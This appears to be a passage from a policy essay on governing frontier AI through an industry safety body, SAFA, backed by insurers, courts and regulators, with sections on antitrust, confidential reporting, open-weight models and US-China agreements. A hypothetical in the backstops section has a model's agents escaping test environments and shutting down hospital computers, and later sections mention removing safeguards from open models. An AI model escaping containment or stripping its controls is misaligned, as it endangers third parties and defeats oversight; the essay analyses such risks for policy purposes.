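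Only Congress can create a full exemption from antitrust law. In 2015 it passed a narrow one, initially for ten years, for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies in 2020. The Act could conceivably cover AI, but Trump has rejected a slowdown and called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

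Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to keep any new exemption narrow. The exemption could list the permitted activities, expire after two or three years, and give antitrust officials access to the records of every meeting. It should not protect agreements on prices or on which companies may compete.

When the order would be to hold back a model, the best remedy is to have a government body decide. SAFA would send its finding to an agency and take no further part in deciding what its members should do. Antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government to act, even when they hope to hurt a competitor. *Allied Tube* limits this protection, because the steel companies in that case could not claim it merely on the ground that governments routinely adopted the association's code.

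The government also has to make the decision itself. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, could be sued under antitrust law for driving cheaper teeth-whitening services out of the market. The board was a state agency, but no official had supervised the decision. A state that gave SAFA's findings automatic legal force could face the same problem.

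## How the backstops work together, and whom they miss

If antitrust law stops SAFA's members from jointly punishing a developer that ignores a finding, insurers, courts or regulators have to apply the pressure instead. A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare what each would add and when.

### A release against SAFA's advice

On 1 March 2027, SAFA finds that a developer's new model is unsafe to release, because its agents can escape their test environments and break into other companies' computers. As in the earlier example, a repair would cost the developer $300 million, here mostly in delayed sales, and reduce its own expected losses by $200 million. The developer plans to release the model unrepaired on 15 March. If it does, the agents will shut down several hospitals' computers in June.

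| Who backs SAFA | By 15 March | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | SAFA warns the public | SAFA suspends the developer, perhaps in the summer |
| An insurer | Cover for the model ends, if the policy requires SAFA's approval | The premium rises at the next renewal |
| Courts | The developer's lawyers warn it about damages | The hospitals sue, and may wait years for payment |
| A regulator that can block releases | An order keeps the model off the market | The developer pays fines if it disobeys |

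If no regulator, insurer or court backs SAFA, some customers may hesitate, but the developer is still $100 million better off for ignoring the finding. The other members also see how little a developer loses by defying SAFA.

An insurer can act on the day a model is released if its policy covers only models that SAFA has passed. Otherwise it usually has to wait for the yearly renewal. Either way, the developer can sell the model without cover unless the law or its customers require insurance.

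Courts award damages last, but the threat of a lawsuit can influence the developer on 1 March, when its lawyers read the finding. If we assume, as before, a $50 billion claim, an even chance of losing and a ten-year wait for payment, the repair saves the developer $96 million in expected damages, just short of the $100 million needed. If the finding raised the victims' chance of winning to 80 per cent, the saving would be $154 million and the developer would make the repair. The finding and the threat of a lawsuit can therefore lead to a repair together even when neither would be enough alone.

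The developer also has to be able to pay. If victims could collect only $20 billion, the saving would fall to $62 million, leaving a gap of $38 million. A regulator with a one-in-four chance of imposing a fine could close that gap with a fine of about $153 million. Without the courts, the fine would have to be $400 million.

With all three behind SAFA, the case might go like this:

1. On 1 March, SAFA sends its finding to the developer, the regulator and the insurer.
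2. By 15 March, the regulator has blocked the release, and the insurer has confirmed that it will not cover the unrepaired model.
3. In May, the developer finishes the repair. SAFA tests the model again and withdraws its finding.
4. The regulator lifts its order, the insurer restores cover, and the developer releases the model about two months late.

If a new administration told the regulator to do nothing, the developer would still face the loss of cover and the prospect of lawsuits.

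Three backstops are less than three times as strong as one, though. An insurer pays damages that a court awards, so an insured developer bears part of that penalty only through its premium. All three also depend on SAFA to notice the fault. Suppose that, once SAFA has noticed a fault, each backstop would stop the unsafe release half the time, independently of the others. At least one would then stop it 87.5 per cent of the time. But if SAFA noticed only 60 per cent of dangerous faults, the three together would stop just 52.5 per cent of unsafe releases. A mistaken finding would also lead all three to act against a developer that had done nothing wrong, so SAFA would need a quick appeals process.

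### What each backstop needs from the others

Insurers need courts, because a developer that never expects to pay for harm to outsiders has no reason to buy cover against it. In a short blog post, Reddy adds that victims must be able to prove what caused the harm. Causation is harder to prove when a model's output passes through several people's hands than when a reactor leaks. Reddy proposes making developers disclose enough for investigators to reconstruct events, and having the law presume causation in some cases.

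Courts benefit from insurance in turn, because victims have more reason to sue a defendant that can pay. Trout cites research showing that courts in many places consider a defendant's insurance, which tends to increase damages. Courts also need a standard of care, which SAFA could help supply. Regulators need people who understand the models, but Trout thinks virtually all such people work in the industry.

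In nuclear power, the NRC requires operators to have insurance, NEIL insures only members of INPO, and INPO has the experts. American AI does not yet have institutions linked in this way. Courts are the easiest place to begin, because they can consider a SAFA standard as soon as one exists. Compulsory insurance and a power to block releases would need new laws.

### Where the backstops conflict

A liability shield for certified developers would weaken both courts and insurers as backstops, because it would remove the threat of damages and the developer's reason to insure against them. Only the regulator would then have much influence over a certified developer. A legislature that wanted to offer a shield should therefore first give a regulator the power to block unsafe models.

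Heavy penalties can also make a body reluctant to find fault. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. SAFA's assessors might do something similar if an adverse finding would automatically cost a company billions. If they reported 80 per cent of serious faults, a $200 million penalty would have an expected cost of $160 million per fault. If a $1 billion penalty made them so cautious that they reported only 10 per cent, the expected cost would be $100 million, and the larger penalty would deter less.

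Graded findings would help, because assessors could report a moderate fault without stopping a release. It would also help to have one group establish the facts and another decide the consequences. INPO and the NRC work roughly this way, since a bad rating from INPO doesn't automatically close a plant.

### Keeping peer reports candid

INPO limits who can see its reports, which helps keep companies open with its inspectors. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for reports on safety incidents that INPO had given the agency in confidence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. But the ruling concerned requests to the government under freedom of information law, so it does not stop an accident victim from demanding a report from the company that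 runs the plant.

American aviation rules protect people who report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots, but it cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

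Airlines also run reporting programmes with the FAA, but courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can see those reports. In 1997 a federal court in Florida gave American Airlines' reports some protection in lawsuits over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect Comair's reports after one of its jets took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died. Congress had barred the FAA from publishing such reports but had not kept them out of lawsuits.

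SAFA would need a statute to protect its inspectors' notes, because it could not count on judges to do so. The statute could also protect what employees volunteer, but leave out a developer's own logs and test results, which victims may need to prove their case.

A good reason to keep the protection narrow is that companies that share a reputation have an interest in keeping bad news quiet, as well as in safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence emerged about both companies. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle before more came out.

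### Do private schemes crowd out public rules?

A private scheme can reduce the pressure to pass a law. Legislators have limited time, and a scheme that looks adequate gives them a reason to work on something else. Officials who rely on the industry's experts may also never hire their own.

The White House accord fits this worry. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Yet the accord does not specify who will choose its auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out.

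Trout takes the concern seriously but replies that private and public rules can support each other. The threat of regulation keeps private schemes working, and insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags. The accord also leaves room for legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

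Government rules can develop alongside an industry's voluntary programme or come only after a major failure. In the chemical industry, they came to cover most of Responsible Care's original activities while the programme was running. On the electric grid, standards stayed voluntary for almost 40 years, until Congress made them compulsory after the 2003 blackout. The grid is the closer comparison for AI, because the White House has also left developers to agree on standards first.

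Congress could reduce the risk by passing rules now that would take effect on a fixed date unless the private scheme had met specific tests by then. The accord's signatories aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That review could serve as an early test, but it will help Congress only if the companies disclose the results.

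### Reaching developers outside the body

Backstops can make it costly for a member to defy SAFA, but some developers will never join. The table shows which other kinds of pressure could influence them.

| Outsider | Market access | Cloud and chip suppliers | Customers' insurers | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer that declines to join | Yes, if a law requires testing | Mainly if it rents computing power | Partly | Not needed |
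| Developer of an open-weight model | Mostly before release | Only users who rent computing power | Business users only | Only if they prevent the release |
| Developer in China | Only for sales abroad | Partly | Foreign customers only | Possibly, but no suitable treaty exists |

American non-members are the easiest to reach. A new AI developer may put off joining, as most of the reactor start-ups outside INPO's scheme have done. If a law required every frontier model to pass a test, this delay would not matter. Suppliers have less influence than such a law would. A cloud company could refuse to serve a careless start-up, but that would not stop Meta, which has its own data centres. A hospital's insurer could insist that the hospital use only tested models, whoever built them, which would give non-members some reason to submit theirs for testing.

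Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them on their own machines. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm at a steady rate over two years, and a regulator acts after three months. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the regulator can shut it off and prevent seven-eighths of the harm. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator can punish the developer and have the official download removed, but existing copies will keep working.

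Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous open model for their customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI while people are using it. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but the paper's judgement that they are ready assumes that the company cooperates and that users lack advanced skills. Anyone who can retrain an open model can remove its built-in safeguards. Controls run by the cloud platform may still work after that, but they don't cover a model running on somebody's own computer. An insurer could refuse to cover a bank that used the model, but this wouldn't stop a criminal gang, which doesn't need insurance.

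Any effective check on an open model therefore has to come before its release. This is also a reason to require such checks only above a high threshold, since most open models are not dangerous and outside researchers learn a great deal from them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A developer in China can ignore SAFA, American courts and American insurers as long as it does no business abroad. A market-access law could require the developer's models to pass a test before American companies bought them, but it would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory from spreading over the internet.

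Chips give the US government another source of pressure. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to the restrictions, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported.

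These limits do not back up safety findings, because a Chinese developer that passed every SAFA test would get no more chips than one that failed. The United States could offer extra chips to developers that accepted outside testing, but Bessent would probably not want to give up any of America's technological lead, which he sees as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

That leaves agreement between governments. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. The United States and China have made several narrower agreements:

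- **September:** During President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides.
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump later said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In China's account, reported by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.
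- **20 November:** Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds.

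None of this lets anyone stop a Chinese developer from releasing an unsafe model. A treaty that did looks unlikely soon, since Trump told the same summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The incident channel is the most useful result so far. Both countries gain from a warning about escaped agents, so the channel could work without penalties, much as warnings between developers can.

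### Does one large outsider defeat the purpose?

If China will not impose limits on its developers, American companies may ask why they should accept them. The answer depends on whether each developer's precautions do some good on their own or only if every developer takes them.

Containment does some good by itself, because a developer that isolates its test environments prevents its own agents from escaping, whatever happens in China. In the base example, five firms that all take the precaution gain $700 million each. If one stays out, each of the other four still gains $500 million, before counting any business it loses to the outsider. That loss would have to exceed $500 million per firm to leave the four worse off than if nobody took the precaution. Even then, the public might gain, because the example leaves out harm to people outside the industry.

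The value of safeguards against misuse depends much more on what the outsider does. If four developers refuse to help with cyberattacks and a fifth offers an equally capable model that will, criminals can use the fifth, and the four have each spent $300 million for very little. If the fifth model is less capable, the four developers' safeguards still deny criminals the most dangerous help for a time, which lets companies repair weaknesses in their software.

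The remaining worry is that careful developers will lose their lead. If American companies are six months ahead, a two-month repair uses up at most a third of it, and less if the developer continues its research during the repair, which a rule covering only releases would allow. A general limit on the pace of research would put much more of the lead at risk, so it would depend on China's agreement far more than a rule against releasing a model with a known, serious fault would.
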